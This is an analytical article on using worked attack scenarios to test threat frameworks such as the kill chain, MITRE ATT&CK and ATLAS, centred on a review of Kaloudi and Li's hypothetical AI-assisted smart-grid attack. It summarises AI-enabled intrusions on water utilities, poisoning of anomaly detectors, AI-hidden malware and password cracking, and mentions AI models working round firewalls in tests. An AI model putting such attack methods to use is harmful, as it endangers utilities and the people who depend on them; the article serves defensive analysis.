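# Using Worked Attack Scenarios to Test Cyber Threat Frameworks for AI

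## Attack stages, threat frameworks and AI in infrastructure

A worked scenario describes one cyberattack, real or imagined, stage by stage. Researchers often write one to test a threat framework, an organised set of categories for describing what attackers do, usually with defences attached. In work on artificial intelligence, the target tends to be a power grid or a water plant. The author follows the attacker from the first look at the target to the physical damage, assigns each step to one of the framework's categories and names a defence against it. A typical scenario is an AI-assisted attack on a smart grid, a power network that runs on digital sensors and remote controls.

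Few attacks on infrastructure involving AI have been publicly documented, which limits the real cases available for testing a framework. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who used commercial AI models against the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 but apparently never reached its control systems. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attackers using AI in a campaign whose victims included municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. In August 2026, US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at a common make of industrial controller, as Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

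Physical disruption also occurred in the same months. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over half a year, causing pressure loss and flooding, and knocked out a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody had publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI by October. The link to AI may be closer than this suggests, because *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the type of controller in the August warning played a key role in the attacks on American water systems. Still, most recorded incidents are either AI-enabled intrusions with no known physical effect or physical disruptions with no confirmed use of AI, and a worked scenario combines the two hypothetically.

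### The kill chain

Many scenarios borrow their stages from the kill chain. The term comes from American military targeting doctrine, which breaks an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that form a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the rest. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea to computer intrusions, using seven stages.

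1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker researches possible targets and selects one.
2. **Weaponization:** the attacker combines an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, with a remote-access program in a file or other package.
3. **Delivery:** the package travels to the target, most often (in the cases Lockheed Martin saw between 2004 and 2010) by email attachment, website or USB stick.
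4. **Exploitation:** the attacker's code runs, because of a software flaw, a deceived user or a system feature that launches code automatically.
5. **Installation:** the code puts a backdoor on the machine so that the attacker can stay.
6. **Command and control:** the machine contacts a server outside the organisation, and the attacker can now operate it from a distance.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the attacker does what the intrusion was for, which may be stealing data, corrupting it, or putting a system out of service.

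Hutchins and colleagues designed the model for long espionage campaigns against office networks, where the typical objective was data theft, and they expected the intruder to work by hand after the sixth stage. A single last stage is probably enough to describe theft, but in an attack on a water plant it has to cover nearly everything of interest: finding the controllers, learning how the process works, changing a setting, and hiding the change from the operators.

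### ATT&CK and ATLAS

In 2013 MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, began ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. Its main units are tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as getting login credentials, and a technique as the "how", such as copying them out of a compromised computer. The tactics have no fixed order and need not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. MITRE regards the catalogue as a more detailed complement to the kill chain.

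MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ordinary business networks in the October 2026 release, and a separate set of 12 tactics and 78 techniques for industrial control systems. An author writing about a power station can draw on this second set, whereas the kill chain has only one stage for everything that happens at the end of an attack. Most entries come from published incident reports, so they stay close to observed behaviour but tend to lag behind it.

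ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) describes it as modelled on ATT&CK, with material from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. MITRE's release notes, *October 2021* (2021), list 16 tactics, 14 of them taken from ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that the two not in ATT&CK are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers how much access the attacker has to a model, since someone who can only send queries through a public interface is in a much weaker position than someone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building a substitute model to practise on.

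Because ATLAS includes demonstrations, an entry does not prove that criminals use the technique. MITRE began grading the evidence in September 2025, and its *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in a research or academic setting. The catalogue also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one phase of a joint project with companies produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS is moving to monthly releases.

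Neither catalogue arranges its techniques into a scenario, so an author who builds one from ATT&CK techniques has to supply the sequence. MITRE maintains a separate tool, Attack Flow, for linking the evidence from an incident in a diagram.

### Whether a chain suits AI attacks

Real attackers skip stages, repeat them and return to earlier ones. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for preferring ATT&CK to the kill chain as a model that AI developers could copy. It calls the kill chain an idealised description of a campaign. It also notes that the kill chain's stages are so broad that defenders have trouble attaching concrete measures to them, which was part of MITRE's motive for creating ATT&CK.

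An espionage campaign may need a long effort to gain and keep access. Prompt injection, which means writing an input that makes a language model produce output its operator did not intend, may require only the public interface. Such an attack skips most of the kill chain's seven stages. Ee and colleagues concluded that a kill chain could be too simple for the variety of AI risks, though they acknowledged that attacks on models might become more elaborate.

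Hutchins and colleagues intended a different use for the chain, which answers the objection. If an attacker must complete every stage, a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them, so the chain serves as a list of places to try. Analysts can also use it to investigate an intrusion. If they catch an intruder at the sixth stage, they can assume that the first five succeeded and look for traces of each. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with one group of attackers who make three attempts in seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit in the process. In March, the attackers reuse the exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, which defeat the December measures, although at least one other measure holds. By June, the defenders have measures in place at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

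That reply seems right about the purpose of a chain but too confident about its strength. An attacker who skips installation removes only one of the places where defenders can intervene. But defenders must close every route through a stage to stop it, and most defences close only one. In laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, described by Help Net Security, AI models that ran into firewalls or other obstacles often switched methods or found a way round. The March attempt in the Lockheed Martin illustration shows the same problem with human attackers.

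A framework that leaves out the order of attack steps can also miss how they are linked. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The actor with the highest risk score had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. This actor stood out for using an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, to link the techniques together and choose the next move. The version of ATT&CK then current had a category for every observed action but none for this linking. A chain model at least draws attention to the connections between steps, even if its inventors had a human attacker in mind.

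### Operational technology and its boundary

In an infrastructure scenario, the attacker usually has to deal with two networks. The office network carries email, billing and records. The other is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. OT relies mainly on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. Operators watch and command them through software known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). These machines are difficult to patch and an operator cannot simply switch them off, a security executive told Sabin, so security staff cannot treat them like office computers.

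Engineers try to keep the office and control networks apart with firewalls and layered zones, so that an intruder in the billing system still has several barriers to cross. Some connections remain because managers want production data and equipment makers want to service their products remotely. At the Monterrey utility, the intruder's AI model identified one such connection, a server that passed data between the two networks and had a web page for monitoring and control. In the Booz Allen test plant, one SCADA gateway had open sessions with fourteen devices, and a foothold on that gateway gave access to all of them.

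Attackers crossed from office networks into control networks before they had AI to help. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter essay by Hammer that draws on federal documents, recounts how ransomware spread this way at a gas company in February 2020. It encrypted the operators' screens but did not affect the controllers. Some attackers don't need to go through an office network at all. In November 2023, intruders reached a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that was connected directly to the internet and still had its factory password.

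The attacker's route affects how much of the kill chain the scenario includes. An attacker who enters through the office network has to go through much of the chain twice, once on each side of the boundary with the control network. An attacker who finds an exposed controller that still has its factory password hardly needs the middle of the chain.

Power grids and water plants commonly use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, for forecasting and anomaly detection. Grid operators have to keep generation equal to demand at every moment, so they use models to predict consumption and the output of wind and solar farms. Water utilities predict demand to schedule pumps and fill tanks. In anomaly detection, a model learns the normal pattern of sensor readings or network traffic and raises an alarm when something departs from it. An attacker could distort forecasts to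 cause wrong decisions about the plant, or stop the detector from raising an alarm so that the attack goes unnoticed.

### AI as the tool and AI as the target

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. In the Monterrey intrusion, for example, the models wrote software for the intruder, searched the office network and tried lists of likely passwords on the gateway. Dragos found no new technique in this, but AI supplied speed and a knowledge of industrial systems that the intruder seemed to lack. The August 2026 warning concerns the same kind of attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the attackers used AI to get into controllers, move on from them, and build tools that pass for legitimate monitoring software.

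An attack on an AI system targets a model, its data or its inputs, and the attacker may use no AI at all. Suppose a water utility trains an anomaly detector on its own sensor records. Someone with access to those records adds false readings for months, until the model treats a dangerous pressure pattern as normal. This method is well known as data poisoning, and *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists it as one of eleven main types of attack on AI. Attackers have also profited from attacks on AI systems outside infrastructure. One ATLAS case study concerns a tax authority's facial recognition system, where losses came to more than $77 million.

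The difference matters when a scenario writer tries to fit each attack into a framework made for the other. In the poisoned-detector attack, the kill chain's reconnaissance and delivery stages have rough counterparts, but no malicious code runs on the utility's computers, nobody installs a backdoor, and no machine reports to an outside server. Patching and antivirus software, the standard defences for those stages, therefore have nothing to fix or detect. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports the same mismatch more generally, with attacks on AI that do not fit the categories security teams use to share information about threats. ATLAS has an entry for poisoned training data, but the scenario writer would still need ATT&CK's industrial catalogue for whatever the attacker then does to the pumps.

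ATLAS focuses on attacks on AI systems, but the Monterrey intruder targeted a login page, and the utility's own AI, if it had any, played no part. When Ee and colleagues examined ATLAS in 2023, the closest match they found for using a model against outside targets was one very general technique, "System Misuse for External Effect". They proposed a separate catalogue for such uses. ATLAS also had gaps in its coverage of attacks on AI systems. Kiribuchi and colleagues named five attacks that were missing from it in 2025, including retraining a model for harmful ends.

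The catalogues have since been converging. MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques for business networks and includes the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure as a recorded campaign. Anyone who reports that an attack has no category therefore has to say which release of the catalogue they used.

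## A written scenario: an AI-assisted attack on a smart grid

In *The AI-Based Cyber Threat Landscape* (2020), Kaloudi and Li of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology asked how the malicious use of AI would change cyber threats. They collected published demonstrations of AI-enabled attacks, built a threat framework from them and applied it to an imaginary attack on a smart grid. They wrote that AI-based attacks did not yet target networked machinery of this kind, but they believed it was vulnerable.

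Their survey is a useful example because it contains every part of the method and they usually cite a study when they give AI a task. Readers can therefore check how closely the evidence for each step resembles the step.

### Eleven demonstrations

Kaloudi and Li searched Google Scholar by hand and found about 27 papers that looked like cases of AI-enabled attack. They kept six, because only these described software that learned how to attack. They excluded work in which a person manipulates a model's inputs, because the AI system is the target in those cases. They then found five more cases by checking the references in the papers they had kept and the later papers that cited them.

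For each of the eleven studies, they recorded what the attacker wants, how AI helps, when in the kill chain this happens and where it could do harm. They also noted a defence if they could identify one. They sorted the studies into five categories.

| Category | What the researchers' software did | Target | Kill chain stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-generation malware | Hid ransomware until a camera saw a chosen person | Video-conferencing software | Delivery; command and control |
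| Next-generation malware | Learned from sensor records how to make a cooling system fail | A supercomputer | Reconnaissance |
| Voice synthesis | Assembled a phone owner's wake phrase and chose a moment to play it | Voice assistants | Weaponization |
| Password-based attacks | Built new guesses from old passwords, one character at a time | Login systems | Weaponization |
| Password-based attacks | Learned the patterns in leaked passwords by training two networks against each other | Login systems | Weaponization |
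| Social bots | Chose Twitter users and wrote phishing posts to suit them | Twitter | Reconnaissance; weaponization |
| Social bots | Generated phishing addresses that filters would miss | Phishing detectors | Weaponization; delivery |
| Social bots | Wrote fake restaurant reviews | Yelp | Weaponization; delivery |
| Adversarial training | Altered malware until a detector classed it as harmless | Malware detectors | Delivery |
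| Adversarial training | Invented internet domain names for malware that resembled real ones | Domain-name filters | Delivery |
| Adversarial training | Learned by trial and error to extract data from a website's database | Web applications | Exploitation |

Most of the studies fall near the start of the kill chain. Six are under weaponization, five under delivery, two under reconnaissance, and one each under exploitation and command and control (four studies appear under two stages). None covers the other two of the seven stages, installation and actions on objectives.

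None of the eleven concerned a power grid, and only one involved physical infrastructure. In that one, Chung, Kalbarczyk and Iyer studied how malware could bring down Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, by interfering with its cooling while making the failure look like an accident.

### Three tiers

The first tier of the framework is the Lockheed Martin kill chain. Kaloudi and Li considered other models, including ATT&CK, and chose the kill chain because it has a well-defined sequence and most attacker-focused models already build on it. They grouped its stages into three phases: planning (reconnaissance and weaponization), intrusion (delivery, exploitation and installation) and execution (command and control, and actions on objectives). Then they gave AI a role at each stage.

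- **AI-targeted** (reconnaissance): AI finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to pick targets. In the Twitter study, it grouped users by profile and activity to find the most valuable ones.
- **AI-aided** (weaponization): AI imitates a human ability, such as writing, to prepare the attack. The example is the fake reviews.
- **AI-concealed** (delivery): AI helps the attack arrive unnoticed, as when a generated phishing address gets past a filter.
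- **AI-automated** (exploitation): AI does work that would otherwise need people, so more attackers can manage it. The example is the program that taught itself to break into a database.
- **AI-evolved** (installation): malware spreads by repeating the same discovery and break-in on one new machine after another.
- **AI-multilayered** (command and control): AI learns from its surroundings and controls parts of the target's behaviour without further orders. The ransomware that waits for a face is the example.
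- **AI-massive** (actions on objectives): the attack as a whole uses AI in at least one stage of each phase.

The fifth and seventh roles have no example from the eleven studies, as the gaps in the table would suggest. Their definitions are also the weakest. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were spreading in the way "AI-evolved" describes long before anyone added AI to them. "AI-massive" is a condition on the whole attack, not a description of what AI does at the last stage. An attacker could meet it by using AI for reconnaissance, delivery, and command and control, then doing the damage with an ordinary script.

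The second tier classifies impact. Kaloudi and Li took it from the security writer Bruce Schneier's observation that computers beat people at scope, speed and scale. A "finely-targeted" attack uses patterns in data to choose victims more accurately. An "automated" attack runs faster than people could carry it out. A "large-scale" attack combines both and could reach millions of devices.

The third tier contains the defences. It has three modules, one for each phase: interpretation for planning, detection for intrusion and self-defence for execution.

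### The attack on meters and data collectors

The scenario concerns the part of the grid that distributes electricity locally, particularly its metering system. Smart meters record each customer's consumption. Data collectors forward readings from many meters to the control centre. They can also pass commands to the meters, including one to disconnect a customer.

The scenario begins after the attacker has compromised one data collector, which has two-way links to other collectors and to meters. A worm planted there can spread to the other collectors and then affect the meters attached to them. Kaloudi and Li support this by quoting a security analysis of metering systems by Hansen, Staggs and Shenoi, which is not one of their eleven AI studies. Their stages include several ways in, such as booby-trapped websites, guessed passwords and phishing emails, but they never say which one the attacker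 used to compromise the first collector.

#### Reconnaissance

The attack begins with the AI-targeted stage, in which the attacker uses AI to observe how the distribution network normally behaves. The attacker learns the network's layout and operation from sensor measurements, then works out which lines matter most to other services in the city. Putting this stage first is slightly odd, because the data collectors process those measurements, and an attacker who can read them has presumably broken in already.

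Kaloudi and Li cite three studies here. All three deal with the power grid's transmission network, which carries power over long distances at high voltage, but the scenario takes place in the distribution network.

Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, wanted to reduce blackouts, and there is no attacker in their work. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts to other lines and may overload one hundreds of kilometres away, so a map of the wires is a poor guide to what will fail next. They therefore drew a different map, an "influence graph", from a large number of simulated blackouts. For each line *i* they counted the times it failed, *P*<sub>i</sub>, and the failures that followed in the next round, *C*<sub>i</sub>. If two lines failed together and three more followed, each of the two got credit for 1.5. Dividing one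 count by the other gives the average number of further failures that the loss of a line brings about:

λ<sub>i</sub> = *C*<sub>i</sub> / *P*<sub>i</sub>

A second set of probabilities describes which lines those further failures are likely to affect. In a small example with nine lines, λ was below 1 for eight lines and 3.78 for the other, which an attacker would want to identify.

The same researchers then simulated every possible pair of initial failures, 4,191,960 in all, in a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. Only 3,170 pairs, about one in 1,300, caused any further failure. This partly supports the scenario, because an attacker has good reason to search for the few pairs that do. But Hines and colleagues started from a trusted engineering simulation of the network, while the attacker in the scenario has to reconstruct the network from sensor readings. No cited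 study shows anyone doing that.

In the second study, *Revealing cascading failure vulnerability in power grids using risk-graph*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2014) did take the attacker's side. They found that choosing targets by their load or number of connections does not produce the strongest attacks, and proposed a new measure for choosing them, the risk graph. Kaloudi and Li themselves call both the risk graph and the influence graph heuristic methods, and neither is AI in the sense that qualified the eleven studies for their survey.

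The third comes closest to what the scenario requires. In *Q-Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grid Against Sequential Topology Attacks*, Yan, He and colleagues (2017) used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The program searched for the order of attacks that would do the most damage to the grid for the least effort, and it succeeded on three standard test systems. This appears to be the only work cited in the scenario that involves both AI and a power grid. But the attacks were simulated, so failed attempts had no consequences for the attacker. On a real network, a few failed attempts would probably alert the operator.

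#### Weaponization

Timing is the main concern at the second stage, because an attacker who strikes several points in sequence has to hit each one at the right moment. Kaloudi and Li propose an AI module to choose these moments, which makes the stage AI-aided. In their scenario, the attacker also prepares malicious websites that look like legitimate ones about infrastructure, and uses AI to crack passwords.

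To show that timing matters, they cite Wang and Rong's *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid*, which simulated attacks on the American grid without any AI. Under some settings of the model, knocking out the most lightly loaded nodes did more harm than knocking out the most heavily loaded ones. The result is surprising, but it concerns where to attack and has no obvious bearing on when to attack.

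The timing module comes from a study of Android phones. In *Using AI to Hack IA*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2018) wrote spyware that posed as a game, recorded the owner's phone calls and pieced together the phrase that wakes the voice assistant. It then played the phrase through the phone's own speaker, followed by commands. The owner might hear this, so the software used the microphone, light sensor and motion sensor to judge whether the moment was safe. Ten volunteers helped the researchers collect data in six everyday settings, with the phone playing its message at a random moment. The attack went unnoticed in 19 of 20 attempts in restaurants, but it failed in all 20 attempts on a quiet road and just as often in a car.

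So the setting made an enormous difference to an attack on a phone, and a program that could recognise the setting would be useful to an attacker. Someone attacking a grid could also wait for a good moment, but they couldn't reuse the phone module, because a data collector has no owner within earshot. They would have to find other signals and train on other data.

Kaloudi and Li cite both of the password studies in their survey. Trieu and Yang trained a network on old passwords to generate new guesses. Hitaj, Ateniese and colleagues (2017), in *PassGAN*, used two networks. One invents passwords and the other tries to tell them from real leaked ones, which makes the invented passwords steadily more realistic. Trained on passwords leaked from one website, PassGAN eventually matched 43.6% of a separate set from the same site and 24.2% of a set from LinkedIn. Combining its guesses with those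 of HashCat, a standard cracking program, matched between 51% and 73% more passwords than HashCat alone.

This kind of AI has since improved. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, includes PassGPT, a 2023 tool based on a language model. PassGPT recovered 41.9% of the passwords in a test set, compared with 23.33% for the best models of PassGAN's type.

These results are strong evidence about cracking leaked password lists but rather weak evidence about breaking into data collectors. A cracking program can test billions of guesses a second against a stolen file of scrambled passwords. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledged that PassGAN needed many more guesses than rule-based tools to get the same number of matches, but they considered this a minor drawback because an attacker can prepare guesses in advance. The extra guesses matter a good deal at a login page, which responds slowly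 and may lock the attacker out. If a device still has its factory password, as the controller at Aliquippa did, an attacker can guess it without a neural network.

#### Delivery

The attacker now sends targeted phishing emails to compromise more collectors, adapting to the surroundings. Each email contains a shortened link that triggers the malicious program when clicked. Kaloudi and Li do not explain how clicking the link would compromise a data collector, which does not receive email. AI hides the program's purpose, and for this Kaloudi and Li rely on DeepLocker, the face-triggered ransomware in the table.

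IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) was a conference talk about a proof of concept. Ordinary targeted malware contains a rule for identifying its victim, which an analyst can find by taking the program apart. DeepLocker replaces that rule with a neural network whose output is the key that decrypts the harmful code. The network produces the right key only when its input matches the target. An analyst who has the program but not the target can't recover the code or, in practice, identify the victim. In the demonstration, the researchers hid a known ransomware program in a video-conferencing application, and a particular person's face unlocked it.

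DeepLocker's method could in principle work on grid equipment, because the trigger can be a feature of the computer system as well as a face or a voice. IBM did not try it there. The nearest precedent in IBM's account is Stuxnet, a worm that looked for industrial control systems of one make and configuration, and recognised them without AI. Compared with Stuxnet, DeepLocker makes the analyst's work harder afterwards, which is an advantage to an attacker but a narrower one than the scenario suggests.

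#### Exploitation and installation

At the fourth stage, the attacker takes over large numbers of smart meters and forms them into a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under common control. The malicious program then sends commands that could switch the meters off all at once. Kaloudi and Li label this AI-automated. They cite the analysis by Hansen and colleagues and an earlier paper by Anderson and Fuloria on who controls the off switch in a smart meter. These two works fit the scenario's equipment better than its other sources do, but neither is among the eleven AI studies. Kaloudi and Li do not cite here the one AI study they placed at exploitation, in which a program learned to break into a website's database.

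Most of the damage also happens at this stage. If the program can disconnect customers, the attacker has reached the objective at stage four, with three stages still to come.

Kaloudi and Li describe installation in a single sentence, in which the malware infects as many nodes as possible and decides for itself where to go. They cite no study for this, and they do not say what a worm with AI could do on a metering network that the worm described by Hansen and colleagues could not. Their own definition of the role gives a reason to doubt the plan, since they note there that infecting a few critical control nodes directly may cause more damage than spreading widely.

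#### Command and control

The attacker doesn't need a channel to send instructions, because the malware already contains a description of its targets and unlocks itself when it finds them. The supporting source is again DeepLocker, and the role of AI is AI-multilayered.

If the claim is right, defenders lose one place to break the chain. A security team can look for traffic to an outside server and block it, but if an attack produces no such traffic, the team has to stop it at another point in the chain.

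The evidence that the malware needs no command channel is thin, however. IBM described how to hide a trigger and a payload, but did not claim that this removes the need for a channel. The malware can start without an order, but the attacker in this scenario wants much more, including a well-timed sequence of strikes on many devices. Kaloudi and Li also write that the malware gives access to other parts of the system "automatically and remotely", and it is hard to see how remote access works without a channel. In the other study they borrow from, on phone spyware, the commands came from a remote server so that the attacker could change them to suit the target.

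Their survey does mention a better source, in which Danziger and Henriques describe a theoretical model of a botnet whose members learn from experience and make their own decisions without a command channel. The scenario does not use this model. An attacker who gave up the channel could not correct a mistake or call off the attack, which may be why the idea is more attractive in theory than in practice.

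#### Actions on objectives

In the last stage, disconnecting electricity interrupts the services that depend on it, and the effects cascade to disrupt an entire city. Kaloudi and Li call this stage "AI-massive" and cite no source for it. Earlier in the survey, they refer to work on how hospitals, transport and industry depend on electricity, which makes some knock-on effects very plausible. But they don't say how many meters would be affected, how much demand would be lost or how long the outage would last, and they don't account for backup generators, so a reader cannot tell whether the result would be an hour of inconvenience or a disaster.

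A model could have partly answered this. The Polish simulation is an example, although its figures do not transfer directly, because switching off meters removes demand but leaves the lines in place. It still shows that failures do not spread automatically. Kaloudi and Li suggest otherwise in their introduction, where they compare smart infrastructure to the butterfly effect and say that when one part collapses, the whole system will.

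To count as AI-massive, the framework's highest category, an attack must use AI in the execution phase, which consists of the last two stages. No study supports the final stage, and the only one supporting the sixth is DeepLocker, a demonstration with a webcam. The attack's AI-massive label therefore depends on that one demonstration.

The scenario's seven stages draw on four of the eleven studies: DeepLocker, the phone spyware and the two on passwords. They do not use the supercomputer study, in which malware learned from a plant's own sensor data how to make it fail. This omission is odd because the attacker does something very similar in the first stage.

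### Three defences for seven stages

Kaloudi and Li put the defences in a diagram beside the attack, using the three modules of the third tier, and do not include them in the descriptions of the seven stages.

The interpretation module, which covers planning, maps how the system normally behaves and where an attacker could get in, to work out what an AI-driven attack would look like. The detection module, which covers intrusion, compares current activity with the interpretation module's profiles and raises an alarm when something departs from them. One example is a neural network that recognises unfamiliar botnet traffic by its behaviour. The self-defence module, which covers execution, learns the best response through reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The hope is that a common language for security machines, which the OpenC2 project was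 developing, will also make responses faster.

The framework therefore divides an attack into seven stages but gives defenders only three responses, which limits how useful the stages are to them. A utility that catches an intruder at delivery gets the same recommendation as one that catches the intruder at installation. By contrast, the defenders in the Lockheed Martin illustration had separate measures for separate stages, so one measure could hold when others failed.

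A defence can also cover only part of its phase. Interpretation is supposed to deal with planning, but an attacker trains a password model and assembles malware on computers that the utility never sees. Knowing what is normal on the grid would help only with the part of planning that touches the grid, such as an intruder reading sensor data. Self-defence has a different problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and an error on a live grid could cut off customers.

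The reviews of the individual studies give more practical advice. Kaloudi and Li suggest countering the password tools with a second login factor and random passwords, and the phishing tool by retraining filters on the addresses it generates. For DeepLocker, they repeat proposals from its makers, such as giving applications less access to sensors and using decoys to mislead the malware. IBM also recommended watching for applications that suddenly behave unexpectedly. The advice that seems most useful for a grid comes from the supercomputer study, which recommends monitoring the control network for intruders, requiring stronger logins on control systems, and checking whether the measurements make physical sense.

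Kaloudi and Li considered existing measures inadequate for the speed of AI-based attacks and thought AI was the best defence against them. But they expected AI defences only to reduce the impact of an attack that someone identifies in time, not to make attacks ineffective.

### What the scenario was for

Kaloudi and Li gave two purposes for the scenario. The first, a smaller aim than validating the framework, was to illustrate how to use it. The scenario does this by showing readers what each label means and where it goes. The second was to raise awareness among utilities, and a vivid account of a city without power probably does that better than a table.

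The other purpose was to identify new attacks so that defenders could prepare for them. The result is mixed, because the combination and the target are new but the AI methods all come from earlier papers. The scenario gives nothing specific for installation or the final stage, where the literature described no methods to draw on.

They also claimed that the plain kill chain cannot properly identify AI-based attacks, because it does not take them into account. Their own scenario makes this hard to accept, because they fitted every step into the original seven stages without adding, splitting or reordering any. The AI labels are still useful, since a defender who reads "AI-concealed" is more likely to ask how malware might hide than one who reads "delivery". But to show that the plain chain misses such attacks, they would have had to analyse the same attack with and without the AI labels and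 compare the results. The chain fits the attack poorly only at the sixth stage, which the attacker skips, and a new label does not help the defender there.

They were more cautious about the framework's completeness, and admitted that their list of attack objectives may miss other things AI could do for an attacker. All eleven studies used a model built for one narrow task, so the framework gives AI a separate role at each stage. It has since become easier to see that the framework has no role for a system that links the stages and decides what to do next. That ability set apart the highest-risk actor in the study of banned Anthropic accounts. "AI-massive" comes closest, but it only requires AI to be present in every phase, so three unconnected tools would satisfy it.

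Other researchers have continued to use the kill chain this way. *Impact of AI on the Cyber Kill Chain*, a later systematic review, examines how attackers' AI tools affect the seven-stage model and offers possible defences. MIT CAMS's *GenAI vs GenAI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity* maps an example of a generative-AI attack on a power grid onto the same chain. Kaloudi later studied how attackers can use machine learning to falsify the sensor data of physical systems. That work and the framework are two of the four contributions of Kaloudi's thesis, *Understanding and Analyzing Emergent Misbehavior on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023).

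## Matching attack steps to defences

A defence mapping is a table that assigns one or more defences to each step of an attack. Kaloudi and Li's mapping used three defence modules to cover all seven attack stages. A finer mapping requires some reasoning about every step, but the finished table usually shows little of that reasoning.

### From a step to a control

The Aliquippa intrusion, through an internet-connected controller that still had its factory password, is simple enough to show the procedure. Mapping defences to this attack would involve four tasks.

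1. Split the attack into steps. The intruders found the controller, logged in and could then interfere with it.
2. State what each step needs in order to succeed. To log in, the intruders needed a network path to the controller and a password they knew or could guess.
3. Choose a control, meaning a security measure, that removes the need. Taking the controller off the public internet removes the path, and a new password removes the easy guess.
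4. Work out who would see the step, and when. A run of wrong passwords could set off an alert, but a login with the right one looks like an engineer at work. The first person to notice might be an operator whose pump has stopped.

Writing down what the attacker needs at each step helps to catch listed defences that would not work. For example, antivirus software is a standard defence against the installation step, but it helps only if the attacker has to install something, and an intruder who has the password may not need to.

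Two controls for the same need can also differ in which attacks they stop and how much they disrupt normal work. A new password stops an attacker who guesses the old one, but not one who steals the new one. Removing the network path stops both attackers, but it also prevents the technician from logging in from home. Such disruptions often decide whether a utility adopts a control, and a plain list of controls leaves them out.

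A warning helps only if someone can act on it before the damage occurs. If a tank takes forty minutes to overflow, an alarm on the operator's screen leaves time to stop the pump, but an analyst who reads a log the next morning can only use it to explain the flood. In the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE added platform and asset context to its detection advice for industrial systems. This should help a utility work out which device would record an attack step, but the utility still has to decide who checks that device's records and how often.

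### The courses-of-action table

When Hutchins and colleagues introduced the kill chain, they matched its seven stages to six actions defenders can take, drawn from American military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, software on the machine can detect the attacker's code, a patch denies it the flaw it needs, and data execution prevention, a memory protection, can disrupt it once it starts. Degrading an attack means slowing or weakening it, and deceiving means sending the attacker somewhere harmless.

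| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | – | – | – | – |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | – | – | – | – |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Queuing | – | – |
| Exploitation | Host intrusion detection | Patch | Data execution prevention | – | – | – |
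| Installation | Host intrusion detection | Confined file area | Antivirus | – | – | – |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Deliberately slow connection | Redirected address lookup | – |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | – | – | Traffic limits | Decoy system | – |

Twenty-two of the 42 cells have an entry. Every stage has some means of detection, but the "destroy" column is empty, presumably because a company should not attack other people's computers. The attacker builds the package in private during weaponization, but the entries for that stage make sense if the defender recognises traces of the attacker's packaging tool when the file arrives, one stage later.

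For a water plant, the bottom row of the table by Hutchins and colleagues is the most important but the least helpful. It has nothing under "deny" or "disrupt", and neither an audit log nor a decoy would stop a pump. Hutchins and colleagues had office networks in mind and no reason to list engineering measures, so anyone who uses their table for infrastructure has to add them.

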